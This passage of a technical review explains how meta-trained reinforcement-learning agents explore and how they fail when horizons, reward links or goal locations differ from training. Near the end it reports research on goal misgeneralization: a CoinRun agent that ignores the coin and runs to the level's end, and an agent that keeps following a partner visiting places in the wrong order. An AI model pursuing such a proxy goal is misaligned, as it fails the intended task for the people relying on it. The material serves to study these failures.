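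*Tape* (2026), a benchmark built on cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules), directly tests horizon mismatch. Seven kinds of agent trained with 32 steps and then had 64, and all of them succeeded less often with the longer horizon. The paper puts the drop at 10–20% and attributes it to strategies that depend on the horizon, but the drop was about 14–15% on held-out rules and only 4–6% on familiar ones. Success rates were also very low even at 32 steps. The best agent on familiar rules went from 0.082 to 0.078. These agents had hardly learned the task at either length, so their results are weak evidence about when a competent agent would stop exploring.

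In *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained for 50 steps with unfamiliar partners maintained stable performance over 500 steps. But an agent can also have stable performance if it stops exploring too early, like the grid-world agent that repeatedly collects the small reward. To detect this mistake, an experimenter would have to compare the agent with one trained for the longer lifetime.

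A transformer in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) passed a stricter test. It was trained on 100 steps of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller decides how much stock to order before knowing the demand, and its choices stayed nearly optimal up to step 200. Its input was only a window of recent steps, so the longer test didn't involve histories of unfamiliar length. The problem may also require little exploration. If the seller sees the full demand afterwards, every order is equally informative, and the best order doesn't depend on how many steps are left.

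Lange and Sprekeler's grid experiment is therefore stronger evidence of premature stopping than most longer tests, because it compares agents with different training lifetimes on the same 100-step test and records both their movements and their rewards. However, it covers only one small environment and one kind of network.

### Learned update rules

In the methods described so far, the agent's weights stay fixed after training, and the agent learns within a task through its memory. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a method from 2020, instead trains an update rule that adjusts the weights of new agents as they learn. The horizon N is the total number of steps for which a new agent trains. The timing of exploration still matters, because an agent needs varied behaviour early in training and reliable behaviour by the end.

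LPG's update rule is a recurrent network. It reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, including the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and the agent's predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. None of these inputs shows how much training is left. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that LPG therefore reduces the randomness of an agent's choices on the same schedule however long training lasts. If that schedule is slow enough to keep an agent exploring throughout a long training run, the agent's choices will still be too random at the end of a short one.

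They gave the rule two more inputs, n/N and log N, where n is the number of steps taken so far. The fraction n/N works like the clock in Lange and Sprekeler's grid world, and log N gives the size of N, which the fraction alone does not. They used the logarithm because N has no upper limit.

With these inputs, the rule reduced randomness more slowly and made smaller updates to the agent's weights when the horizon was longer. Randomness ended at about the same low level for all but the shortest horizons. In new grid worlds, the final reward was higher than LPG's at every horizon tested. In one task with sparse rewards, the new rule reached its best performance in an eighth of the training steps LPG needed. In another task with dense rewards, agents trained with the new rule kept improving after LPG had levelled off.

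Giving LPG a tuned schedule for its learning rate, which controls the size of updates, made almost no difference. This suggests the gain came from changing what the rule rewards over time, not just from slowing its learning.

A second version used another learned rule, Learned Policy Optimization, which Jackson and colleagues trained on a single simplified video game with 10 million steps. Its inputs included n/N but not log N, because the horizon never varied in training. The rule favoured random, optimistic behaviour at the start and cautious, predictable behaviour at the end. It did well on simulated robots with 50 million steps, so a rule based on the fraction alone can sometimes work over a longer horizon.

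### Why the training method mattered

The two extra inputs weren't enough alone. LPG's original training method uses meta-gradients, which measure how a small change to the update rule would alter the reward of the agent it trains. Computing them requires storing every update in between, and memory runs out long before the agent's training ends, so researchers cut the computation off after a small number of updates. The outer training then optimizes the rule for how well the agent does a few updates later. Exploration that raises reward only near step N gets no credit, much as trying arm B gets none in the jackpot problem when H is too small.

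Evolution strategies avoid the cut-off:

1. Take the current update rule and make two variants by adding a random change to its parameters and subtracting the same change.
2. Use each variant to train a new agent on the same task, all the way to step N.
3. See which agent does better at the end.
4. Repeat this for many random changes and move the rule towards the winners.

The method does not need to trace how one update led to the next, so it can score a rule by the result of a whole lifetime. When Jackson and colleagues trained their horizon-aware rule with truncated meta-gradients instead, it performed worse at every horizon. The rule did not use its horizon input consistently. The size of its updates changed with n/N but followed nearly the same schedule for every N.

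The comparisons separate the effect of the added inputs from that of the training method fairly well. In the main experiments, Jackson and colleagues also used evolution strategies to train ordinary LPG, so the advantage over it comes from the added inputs. The comparison with meta-gradients changes only the training method. But the meta-gradient rule also did worse at short horizons, where the cut-off should matter less, so some of its shortfall may come from less effective training in general.

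A rule written by hand can also take account of the horizon. *Planning to Learn* (2026) derives one for deciding how much weight a learner should give each training example. If the learner currently gets an example right with probability σ(z), where σ turns a score z into a probability, and could raise the score by H in the time remaining, the weight is

σ(z + H) × (1 − σ(z)),

the chance of success by the end times the error still left. Take one example that the learner gets right 1% of the time and another that it gets right half the time. With H = 10, the hard example gets about twice the weight of the easier one. When H has fallen to zero, it gets about a twenty-fifth of the weight. The rule concerns which examples to work on and not which arms to try, but the reasoning is the same, because a difficult investment makes sense only with enough time for it to pay off.

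### The evidence for exploring too long

The grid-world results show clearly that agents can stop exploring too early, but the evidence that they explore too long is weaker. Lange and Sprekeler found that agents did worse when the test lifetime was shorter than the training lifetime, but they mapped where agents went only in tests of 100 steps. Some drop in reward per step is also unavoidable in a shorter lifetime, because even the best search takes up a larger share of it.

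Jackson and colleagues' training curves come closer to showing over-exploration. At any given step, an agent in a long training run typically performed worse than one in a shorter run, and it overtook the shorter run's final result only later. This is sensible if the long run continues to its end. If someone stopped it early, the agent would have given up performance for exploration it never got to use.

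The Gittins index, a hand-written rule, shows a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues point out that a trained network can beat it in short games by exploiting sooner. With 50 arms and 10 pulls, their network earned 6.7 on average and the index earned 6.5. With 1,000 pulls, the network earned 890 and the index earned 944. However, they trained a separate network for each combination of arms and pulls, so the figures don't show how a network performs with a number of pulls it wasn't trained on.

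*Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) reports a possible case in a language-model agent that moves objects around a simulated home. The agent completed 51.5% of its tasks with a limit of 30 steps, did better with 50, and did slightly worse with 100 than with 50. The paper suggests that when the agent has many steps, it tries more exploratory actions instead of committing to a placement. Alternatively, the paper says, early mistakes may have more time to compound. The results can't distinguish between these explanations without a count of exploratory actions at each step limit.

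### Telling the agent how much time it has

In 2026, several groups trained agents to take a stated budget into account. Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, write the problem as a recursion. Let V(s, b) be the most an agent can expect to collect when it has information s and b steps left. Then

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + E V(s′, b − c(a)) ], with V(s, 0) = 0,

where a is any action the agent can still afford, R its expected immediate reward, c its cost in steps, and s′ what the agent knows afterwards. A detour into an unexplored room may have R = 0 and still be the best choice if b is large. An agent without b as an input has to treat two situations as one even though they call for different actions.

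Meher and colleagues' agent searches a simulated home for every object of some type, such as chairs, using only a camera, an instruction and a countdown. An agent with more time will usually find more chairs even if it ignores the countdown, so a higher count alone doesn't show that the countdown affects the search. They therefore kept the home, the starting point and the model the same and changed only the stated budget. With 50, 150, 400, 800 and 2,000 steps, the agent found 1, 1, 13, 16 and 16 of the 16 chairs it could reach. The longer paths weren't just continuations of the shorter ones, and the biggest change came between 150 and 400 steps. This example comes from one home, but it shows directly that the stated budget changed how the agent searched.

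An agent needs suitable training to use a stated limit. In a pilot with an existing navigation model, a shorter stated limit sometimes led to more actions. Meher and colleagues trained their agent to imitate a planner that had access to the budget, and they compared two such planners. One was given the location of every object. The other was given only the kinds of rooms where each object tends to be, and had to enter a room to find out what was in it. The first planner collected more objects, but agents trained on the second did better, finding 72.7% of reachable objects in 2,000 steps compared with 65.5%. A planner that has every object's location never has to search, so its demonstrations contain no decisions about whether a search is worth the time.

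Agents trained to adjust to a budget can continue to do so when their tasks change. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, using rewards that depend on a stated step budget. The agents still adjusted to the budget in harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and in a separate environment called ASTRA without further training. They generally kept to the budget better and used it more effectively than agents trained with a standard reward.

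Researchers also choose the mix of budgets used in training. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trained a single search policy on budgets from 1 to 5. Training began with equal shares for each budget, then automatically shifted toward the budgets where accuracy was lowest. The tightest budget ended up with the largest share. Too much practice on tight budgets also has a risk. *e3* (2025) found that training language models on hard problems with short budgets suppresses exploration.

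### When the stated horizon is wrong

All of these methods need someone to tell the agent the true horizon. Jackson and colleagues' rule takes N as given and includes no way to check it. The bandit table gives an idea of how much reward an agent would lose if N were wrong. Suppose an agent has learned to make the best fixed number of exploratory pulls for whatever horizon it is told. If someone tells it to expect 1,000 pulls and the game ends after 100, it explores 17 times and finishes with −12 on average, whereas it would have finished with 0 if it had never pulled the uncertain arm. If someone tells it to expect 100 and the game lasts 1,000, it never explores and gives up 42.

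Often nobody knows how much time the agent will have. The 2021 experiment with unfamiliar partners tested longer horizons because a slow partner can make a shared task take longer than expected, and the agent can't easily tell when the task will end.

Hand-written bandit rules can avoid this problem. Rules based on confidence bounds, such as UCB, set the size of their bonus using a permitted probability of error. Designers often choose 1/T² for this probability, which requires knowing the horizon T. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) describes the usual fix, which is to replace T with the current step t. The permitted error probabilities, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, then add up to no more than π²/6 however long the game lasts. The rule works without a stated horizon, but it still can't reduce its exploration as the end approaches.

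## When the relation between rewards changes

In a two-armed bandit where a good left arm always comes with a bad right arm, every pull of the left arm is also evidence about the right one. An agent that has learned this link needs much less exploration. If the next set of tasks lacks the link, the agent gets no direct sign of the change, because it still sees two arms and has the same number of pulls.

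Wang and colleagues studied this with five sets of two-armed bandits. In all five, each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, so an arm's average reward is its probability of giving a 1.

| Set | Left arm's probability p | Right arm's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1, regardless of p |
| Uniform | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 − p |
| Easy | 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 − p |
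| Medium | 0.25 or 0.75 | 1 − p |
| Hard | 0.4 or 0.6 | 1 − p |

In every set except the independent one, the arms are linked because their reward probabilities add up to 1. The easy, medium and hard sets differ in the gap between the better and worse arms' probabilities, which is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The smaller the gap, the longer it takes to tell the arms apart.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on each set, froze the weights, and tested the networks on all five sets. Every game had 100 pulls in both training and testing, so only the payouts changed.

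### Losses in both directions

Networks trained on any of the linked sets did worse on independent bandits than networks trained on independent arms. Networks trained on independent arms, in turn, did worse on every linked set than networks trained on linked arms. Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to a policy that relies on a link independent bandits don't have, and the second to a network that never learned to use the link.

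As in their first experiment, each score averages the best five of 100 training runs. They picked those five separately for each pairing of agent and test task, using games that didn't count towards the score. The scores therefore come from the runs that did best on each kind of bandit, and a typical run may have transferred worse. This makes the losses on independent bandits more convincing, because even the best five runs had them.

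Networks trained on linked arms performed about as well on linked bandits as the Gittins index. The index is not a strong benchmark here, because it treats the arms as independent and so ignores the link. Comparing these networks with ones trained on independent arms is more informative, because the two groups had the same architecture and inputs and differed only in their training tasks.

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on the same five sets, but trained with evolution strategies, whereas Wang and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They report that, averaged over three training runs, the recurrent network reproduced the earlier average performance. The pattern therefore probably doesn't depend on one training algorithm, although the results for particular pairings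 could still differ.

### A learner that takes the link for granted

The scores show that a false assumption about the link costs reward, but not which mistakes cause the loss. An ideal learner makes the mistakes easier to see. Suppose it is certain that it is playing an easy bandit, so that one arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It only has to work out which arm is which, and it can summarise everything it knows in one number:

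odds = P(left is the good arm) / P(right is the good arm).

The odds that the left arm is the good one start at 1. If the left arm pays, the learner multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, because a good arm is nine times as likely to pay as a bad one. If it doesn't pay, the learner divides them by 9. The updates are reversed for the right arm, so a success on the left and a failure on the right are the same evidence.

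This learner therefore never has a reason to probe. Both arms are equally informative, so it may as well pull the one it currently favours. When the odds are even, it chooses at random on the first pull and stays with its current arm on later ones. To follow this rule, it only needs to track each arm's lead, which is the number of results in that arm's favour minus the number against it. A lead of 1 means odds of 9 to 1, a lead of 2 means 81 to 1, and so on.

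The rule works very well on easy bandits. Even in an endless game, the learner would pull the worse arm only 0.78 times on average, and the random first choice accounts for 0.5 of that. An agent that trains on linked arms can therefore maximize its reward without learning to give up any reward for information, unlike the agent in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed task. If it later faces independent arms, it lacks this skill because its training never rewarded it.

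### Two good arms

The same learner might then face a bandit whose two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9. Both arms give rewards more than half the time, which is impossible under the learner's assumptions.

On the 0.7 arm, successes outnumber failures, so the arm's lead tends to grow. The chance that the lead ever falls one step below its starting point is (1 − p)/p, which is 3/7 for this arm and 1/9 for the 0.9 arm. At the start of the game, one step down makes the learner switch. After a switch, the new arm already has a lead of 1, so the learner switches back only if that lead falls two steps below its starting point. The chance of this is the square of the earlier one, 9/49 for the 0.7 arm and 1/81 for the 0.9 arm.

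The outcomes are then:

- If the first pull happens to be on the 0.7 arm, the learner stays there from the start with probability 4/7. Counting the rare games in which it leaves and comes back, it ends up on that arm for good in 57.6% of games.
- If the first pull is on the 0.9 arm, it ends up on the 0.7 arm for good in 9.1% of games.

Since the first arm is random, the learner settles forever on the worse arm in exactly one third of games and loses 0.2 per pull from then on. This is premature stopping, and more pulls only increase the learner's confidence in its choice. If it starts on the 0.7 arm and gets 70 successes in its first 100 pulls, successes lead failures by 40, and the learner's odds that it is on a 90% arm are 9⁴⁰ to 1, or more than 10³⁸ to 1. The learner's model includes only two success rates, 90% and 10%, and although the record fits 90% poorly, it fits 10% even worse.

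### Two poor arms

The same learner has the opposite problem when the reward probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4. Both arms usually give no reward, so whichever arm the learner is choosing keeps losing its lead.

The lead falls by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per pull on the 0.3 arm and 0.2 per pull on the 0.4 arm. After the first switch, every visit to an arm starts with a lead of 1 and ends when the lead has fallen by 2, to −1. Visits therefore last an average of 2/0.4 = 5 pulls on the worse arm and 2/0.2 = 10 on the better arm. The learner keeps switching until the game ends and wastes a third of its pulls on the worse arm.

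The learner always pulls an arm it rates at least as highly as the other, so none of these pulls is strictly a probe. But in effect it over-explores, because it keeps returning to the worse arm long after the evidence should have ruled that arm out. After 1,500 pulls, it will have pulled the worse arm about 500 times and the better one about 1,000 times. By then, anyone who compared the average payouts would be almost sure which arm was better. The learner can't draw this conclusion because it keeps only the lead, which doesn't record how often each arm has paid.

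The same false assumption therefore makes the learner stop exploring too early on one bandit and explore too much on another. An experimenter who observed it on only one bandit might wrongly conclude that it explores too little in general, or too much.

The ideal learner here updates its odds correctly after every reward, given its assumption, and still goes wrong. This also differs from a failure to learn at all. Kirsch and colleagues describe such a failure, in which a recurrent network trained only on bandits whose first arm gives much larger rewards than the second would learn to favour the first arm whatever rewards it received.

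### How much the false assumption costs

The same formula gives one third in both examples. It depends on how far each arm's probability is from 0.5, where successes and failures cancel out. This distance is w for the worse arm and b for the better one.

| True payouts | What the learner does in the long run |
|---|---|
| Both above 0.5 | Settles on the worse arm with probability w/(w + b) |
| Both below 0.5 | Spends a share b/(w + b) of its pulls on the worse arm |
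| One above, one below | Settles on the better arm |

For 0.7 and 0.9, the distances from 0.5 are 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.2/0.6 is one third. For 0.3 and 0.4, they are 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.1/0.3 is also one third.

In half of all independent bandits, one arm lies above 0.5 and the other below it. The link is false there too, but the learner still finds the better arm eventually. Averaged over all independent bandits, its long-run loss is about 0.019 per pull, compared with 0.167 for picking arms at random. That comes to roughly 2 points over 100 pulls and 19 over 1,000, plus what it loses during early exploration. The regret of a rule such as UCB would level off, but this learner's would keep growing at the same rate. Tests of 100 pulls, like those of Wang and colleagues, may therefore understate the loss in longer games.

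However, a trained network may not behave like the ideal learner. Long records with 70% successes almost never occur in easy bandits, so outer training barely shapes how the network responds to them. The calculation shows only the effect of the assumption. To find out whether a network makes the same mistakes, an experimenter would have to test it on chosen pairs of payouts and record its switches. An average regret score wouldn't be enough, because it combines games where the network settled too soon with games where it never settled.

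### Missing a link that exists

An agent trained on independent arms makes a different kind of mistake on linked ones. Suppose the left arm has given a reward on 6 of 10 pulls and the agent hasn't tried the right arm.

If the arms are linked, the left arm has a lead of 2, and the best policy is to keep pulling it. An agent that assumes the arms are independent has learned nothing about the right arm and gives it a 5/12 (42%) chance of being better. With 90 pulls left, that makes the right arm worth trying. But in a linked bandit, pulling the right arm gives no more information than pulling the left arm again. On a medium bandit whose left arm is the good one, each pull of the right arm loses 0.5 on average.

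These pulls are real probes, and they would make sense in the bandits the agent trained on. Standard UCB and Thompson sampling have the same weakness, because they also learn about each arm only from its own payouts. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes tailor a rule to a particular link between rewards, but this usually takes a lot of analysis for each problem. A network can learn the link just by training on bandits that have it. But the link then becomes part of the network's strategy, and the network may have no way to drop it.

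### Transfers that worked, and one that didn't

Some task changes did little harm. Networks trained on easy or medium bandits did well on the uniform set, which covers a much wider range of payouts. They also matched or slightly outperformed networks trained on the hard set when tested on that set.

The ideal learner suggests why. On medium bandits, a result changes the odds by a factor of 3 instead of 9, and on hard bandits by a factor of 1.5. The learner should be less confident after each pull, but it should still pull whichever arm has the lead. The same holds for the uniform set. The best policy is therefore identical on all four linked sets, and only the number of mistakes it makes along the way differs:

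| Set | Factor per result | Pulls of the worse arm in an endless game | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0.78 | 0.625 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hard | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

These are calculated values for ideal play. Wang and colleagues found the same order of difficulty, with the easy set easiest to learn and the hard set hardest.

The good transfers are therefore weak evidence that a network can adjust its exploration. The network did not have to detect that the bandits had changed, because the policy that suited its training tasks also suited the new ones. Among these five sets, only a move between linked and independent arms calls for a different policy, and the networks did badly on that move in both directions.

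Contrary to this account, networks that trained on hard bandits did relatively poorly on the other linked sets. A network that had learned the best policy for hard bandits would also have had the best policy for the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that training only on hard cases may leave the network more constrained by its prior knowledge, perhaps because the original problem is so difficult.

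The rewards support the second part of that suggestion. Always pulling the better arm of a hard bandit earns 60 points in 100 pulls, compared with 50 for picking at random, while luck alone shifts the total by about 5. On an easy bandit, the better arm earns 90. Easy bandits therefore give a much clearer training signal about which behaviour earns more. If networks trained on the easier sets really did slightly better on hard bandits than networks trained on hard bandits, then the hard training worked poorly even for the tasks it used. In that case, the networks transferred poorly because training had failed, not because they carried over a strategy that had once been right.

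Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, claims more broadly that most meta-learning methods learn very quickly on one distribution of tasks but don't generalise well beyond it. The bandit results show more specifically that a large change in the payouts can be harmless if the best policy stays the same, and that a network can fail on bandits whose individual arms look familiar. Each arm in the uniform set has the same range of payouts as an arm in the independent set, and only the relation between the two arms differs.

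### Payouts that change during a game

So far, each arm's payout has stayed fixed within a game. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on "restless" bandits, in which the payouts change as the agent plays. The arms were linked as before, with payout probabilities p and 1 − p. In some games p changed slowly and in others quickly, and the rewards were the network's only information about which kind of game it was in.

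The faster the payouts change, the sooner old evidence goes out of date. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simple model of learning, makes this precise. After each reward r, it updates its estimate V of an arm's payout to

V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a reward from five updates ago counts only 1/32 as much as the latest one. With α = 0.1, it counts 59% as much. A high rate suits payouts that change quickly, and a low one suits payouts that change slowly.

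The network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best single learning rate, 0.5. Each of these rules had to use one setting for both kinds of game. Thompson sampling, for example, allowed for drifting payouts but used a single drift speed in every game.

Lower regret alone doesn't prove that the network changed its learning rate, so Wang and colleagues examined its choices:

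1. They grouped its games into blocks of ten, each with only slow or only fast changes.
2. They fitted Rescorla–Wagner models to the choices. Some models allowed a different learning rate in each block, and others kept it fixed.
3. They compared the fits using a score that penalises extra parameters.
4. As a check, they did the same with choices made by an actual Rescorla–Wagner learner whose rate was fixed at 0.5.

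Models with a varying learning rate fitted the network's behaviour better, and the estimated rates were higher in the blocks with fast changes. Letting the rate vary didn't improve the fit for the fixed-rate learner, so the method didn't detect an adjustment where there was none. The fit for the network also improved when the models allowed for occasional choices unrelated to the estimated payouts. This suggests that the network wasn't using exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and the fitted rates are best read as a summary of its behaviour.

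This is good evidence that a network with fixed weights can adapt its way of learning to the game it is in. But outer training had included both speeds of change, so the adjustment was part of the strategy it learned. The experiment doesn't show what the network would do if the payouts changed faster than in any training game, or not at all. It also provides little evidence about probing, because with linked arms the network could follow both payouts by watching either one.

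The ideal learner shows what could go wrong outside the trained range. Suppose it still believes that it is playing an easy bandit, but now expects the two arms to swap places with probability 0.1 between pulls. However many successes it has just had, it believes there is a 10% chance that the arms have swapped since the last pull, so its odds that the same arm is still the better one stay below 9 to 1. One failure divides those odds by 9 and brings them below even, so the learner switches arms after every failure.

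In a bandit that changes at this speed, switching after every failure is the best policy. In an easy bandit that never changes, the good arm fails once in ten pulls, and the learner switches to the bad arm each time, so it spends 10% of its pulls there throughout the game. A learner that treated the arms as fixed would pull the bad arm 0.78 times in total. Training on a range of speeds would let the learner lower its estimate of the speed of change to the slowest in that range, but if the range didn't include zero, it would still act as if the arms could swap.

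## When the reward or the useful information lies somewhere new

In a bandit, the agent can pull any arm at any step. When an agent has to travel to find reward, its exploration strategy also determines which places it never visits, and the reward may have moved to one of them.

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* with a small navigation task. The agent starts at the centre of a circle and has 100 steps to find a goal on the edge. The experimenters divided the edge into four parts (left, right, top and bottom), trained each agent on goals in one part and tested it on goals in the others. In the sparse version, the reward is zero unless the agent comes within a set distance of the goal, so an agent on the wrong side gets no hint of where to go.

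Xiong and colleagues tested three methods. RL² and VariBAD keep their weights fixed and adapt to a new task through a recurrent memory. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) adapts by changing its weights. Its outer training optimizes the starting weights so that a little ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to master a new task. They also ran versions of RL² and VariBAD that kept updating all their weights on the new task.

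### A fixed path to the left

To see how well an agent copes with a new task, they calculated a "consistency score":

score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained).

R_adapted is the reward the trained agent earns after adapting to the new task. R_untrained is what the same kind of network earns with random initial weights, and R_scratch is what that network earns after training on the new task alone. A score of 1 means the agent ended up as good as one trained from scratch, and a score of 0 means it did no better than an untrained network. If the untrained network earns 2, the one trained from scratch earns 42 and the adapted agent earns 12, the score is (12 − 2)/(42 − 2), or 0.25.

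| Method | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| RL², fixed weights | 0.05 | −0.49 |
| RL², continued weight updates | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| VariBAD, continued weight updates | 0.29 | 0.91 |

These scores are averages over all pairings in which the training and test goals lay in different parts of the edge. The gap between 0.42 and 0.29 is weak evidence that RL² copes better than VariBAD, because the scores come from only three training runs. The gap between the scores near zero and the scores with continued updates is much larger.

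Xiong and colleagues also plotted the paths of a VariBAD agent that had trained on goals to the left and now faced goals to the right. With its weights fixed, it followed the same path to the left and never looked anywhere else. Searching there made sense in training, when the goal was always on the left. In the new task it is fixed probing, because the agent can't learn where the goal is by following that path.

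### When every reward is zero

MAML was free to change its weights and still scored 0.00. To adapt, it uses policy gradients, which make the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the reward the episode earned. In the simplest form,

change in weights ∝ E[ G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ) ],

where G is the episode's total reward and π(aₜ) is the probability the agent gave to the action it took at step t. If G is zero in every episode, the whole expression is zero. Xiong and colleagues found exactly this. The MAML agent explored only a small area in the direction of its training goals, never reached a reward on the other side, and had gradients of zero throughout adaptation.

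More attempts don't help much, because each one uses the same strategy. The agents had 5 million steps, or 50,000 episodes, to adapt. If an agent had a 1% chance per episode of straying to the goal, it would find it about 500 times. If the chance were one in a million, the agent would have a 95% chance of never finding it. An agent can therefore be worse off with a trained exploration strategy than with none, because a network that starts from scratch has no learned preference for the left, and its aimless early movements are more likely to reach the other side.

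Continued updates helped the VariBAD agent because parts of its network can learn without reward. One part learns to predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and its output feeds into the policy. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future reward. As these parts changed, the agent began to wander and sometimes ended up on the right. Xiong and colleagues suggest that MAML did worse because it lacks these parts. RL² also improved, even without VariBAD's separate prediction network, so the critic may account for much of the effect.

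The updates caused this wandering by accident, and nothing directed it towards places the agent hadn't tried. Xiong and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the goal, which may be why both methods stayed well below 1. Agents also generally found it harder to move to the opposite side of the circle than to a neighbouring part.

Results improved when the experimenters continued outer training on many goals from the new region instead of adapting to one goal at a time. RL² then scored 0.71 and VariBAD 0.79, this time relative to outer training from scratch in that region, while MAML stayed at about zero. Xiong and colleagues suggest that more varied experience helped the networks identify their task. The agents also had four times as many steps, and a stray path is more likely to hit a goal when the goals are spread out.

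Someone still has to decide when to start the updates. Keeping them on all the time would avoid that decision, but doing so made VariBAD's performance dip on some familiar tasks, especially sparse navigation.

Measuring speed alone would have hidden MAML's failure. Xiong and colleagues also compared how long each agent took to reach its own best performance. MAML did extremely well on this measure in the sparse task, because its best performance was close to useless and so took almost no time to reach.

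### When feedback arrives everywhere

In the dense version of the task, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. On a circle of radius 1 with the goal at the far right, the agent gets −2 at the far left, −1 at the centre and 0 at the goal. Even an agent that heads left earns slightly more in episodes where it strays less far, so policy gradients can gradually turn it toward the goal. MAML scored 0.80 on this version.

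RL² and VariBAD received the same informative rewards, but with fixed weights they scored below zero, worse than an untrained network. This is probably because they walked away from the goal while an untrained network stayed nearer the centre. The problem differs from the one with sparse rewards, where the agent gets no evidence of its mistake. With dense rewards, the fixed-weight agents had that evidence at every step, but their training hadn't taught them to respond by turning round.

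An agent can miss even a visible reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin to the middle, the agent typically ignored it and ran to the end. It earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it seems to have collected coins only by accident. Modest variety in training was enough to prevent this, since agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

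### A clue that stops being true

Useful information can also move or disappear while the reward stays where it was. The eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues is a good task for calculating how much reward an agent would lose as a result. One of the first ten arms, the target, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives a tenth of the target arm's number, so pulling it reveals the target. The network pulls the eleventh arm first and then the target, which earns 20.55 on average over the five pulls.

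The alternative is to ignore the clue and search the first ten arms without repeats. If the target turns up on pull k, the agent has earned 1 on each earlier pull and earns 5 from then on, for a total of 29 − 4k. Each of the five possible values of k has a probability of 1/10, and half the time the agent doesn't find the target and earns 5. The average is

(25 + 21 + 17 + 13 + 9)/10 + 5/2 = 11.0.

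Suppose the eleventh arm now points to one of the ten arms at random. An agent that always follows the clue earns 0.55 on the first pull and an average of 1.4 on each of the other four, for a total of 6.15. An agent that searches still earns 11.0, because it never used the clue. Wang and colleagues report no results for a trained agent on this altered task, so these figures show how much reward an agent would lose by following the clue, not what their network would do.

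A third strategy is to pull the eleventh arm, try the indicated arm once, and search the rest if that arm gives a reward of only 1.

| Strategy | Clue always right | Clue random |
|---|---|---|
| Get the clue and obey it throughout | 20.55 | 6.15 |
| Get the clue, test it once, then search if it is wrong | 20.55 | 8.55 |
| Ignore the clue and search | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The first two strategies earn the same reward in training, where the named arm always yields 5, so training on total reward doesn't favor the second. When the clue is random, they differ by 2.40, the reward lost by sticking with an arm that has already turned out to be wrong. The remaining loss of 2.45 comes from pulling the eleventh arm at all. An agent could avoid the first loss by reacting to a single bad result. Avoiding the second would require knowing before the game that the clue was worthless, or learning this over several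 games. The network's memory resets after each game, so with fixed weights it would pull the eleventh arm every time.

Suppose the clue is right with probability r and otherwise names one of the nine wrong arms at random. An agent that always obeys it earns 4.55 + 16r, which beats searching when r is above about 0.40. If the agent tests the clue first, the threshold drops to about 0.28. A habit of consulting the clue would therefore not be a mistake even if the clue were fairly unreliable.

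### A guide who leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues describe a real agent in a similar position. It moved around a simulated 3D world and had to visit five places in an order that changed from task to task. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, the world sometimes contained a partner that visited the places in the correct order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to repeat the order from memory once it was alone, so it did not lose reward searching for the order itself.

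The experimenters then replaced the partner with one that visited the places in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information to detect that something was wrong. It would have done better to follow the partner until the first penalty and then explore alone.

This resembles obeying the clue throughout, although a guide that is always wrong is easier to detect than a random one. Training may also have made the habit unusually strong, because the agent was also trained to predict where its partner was, which encouraged it to attend to the partner, though not to follow it.

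Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that merely happened to match the intended one in training. Here, that goal would be following the partner. Their definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. The same behaviour fits an agent that still aims for reward but has learned only one way to find the order. The skills they list for this agent are moving through the world and imitating others, and neither would let it work out an order alone. If it had never learned to search, it had no other strategy to use when following the partner failed.

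### Asking for what is already known

Questions can also be probes. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt describing a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. According to the prompt, an expression could contain "zero or more unknown variables", and the system would ask for any unknown values before giving the answer. The prompt then gave ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, so the system always asked two questions before answering.

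The experimenters then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns. For each number, they generated 100 different prompts and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or with an answer. The model generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it asked an unnecessary question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked for the value of 6, then answered 8 after the user supplied it.

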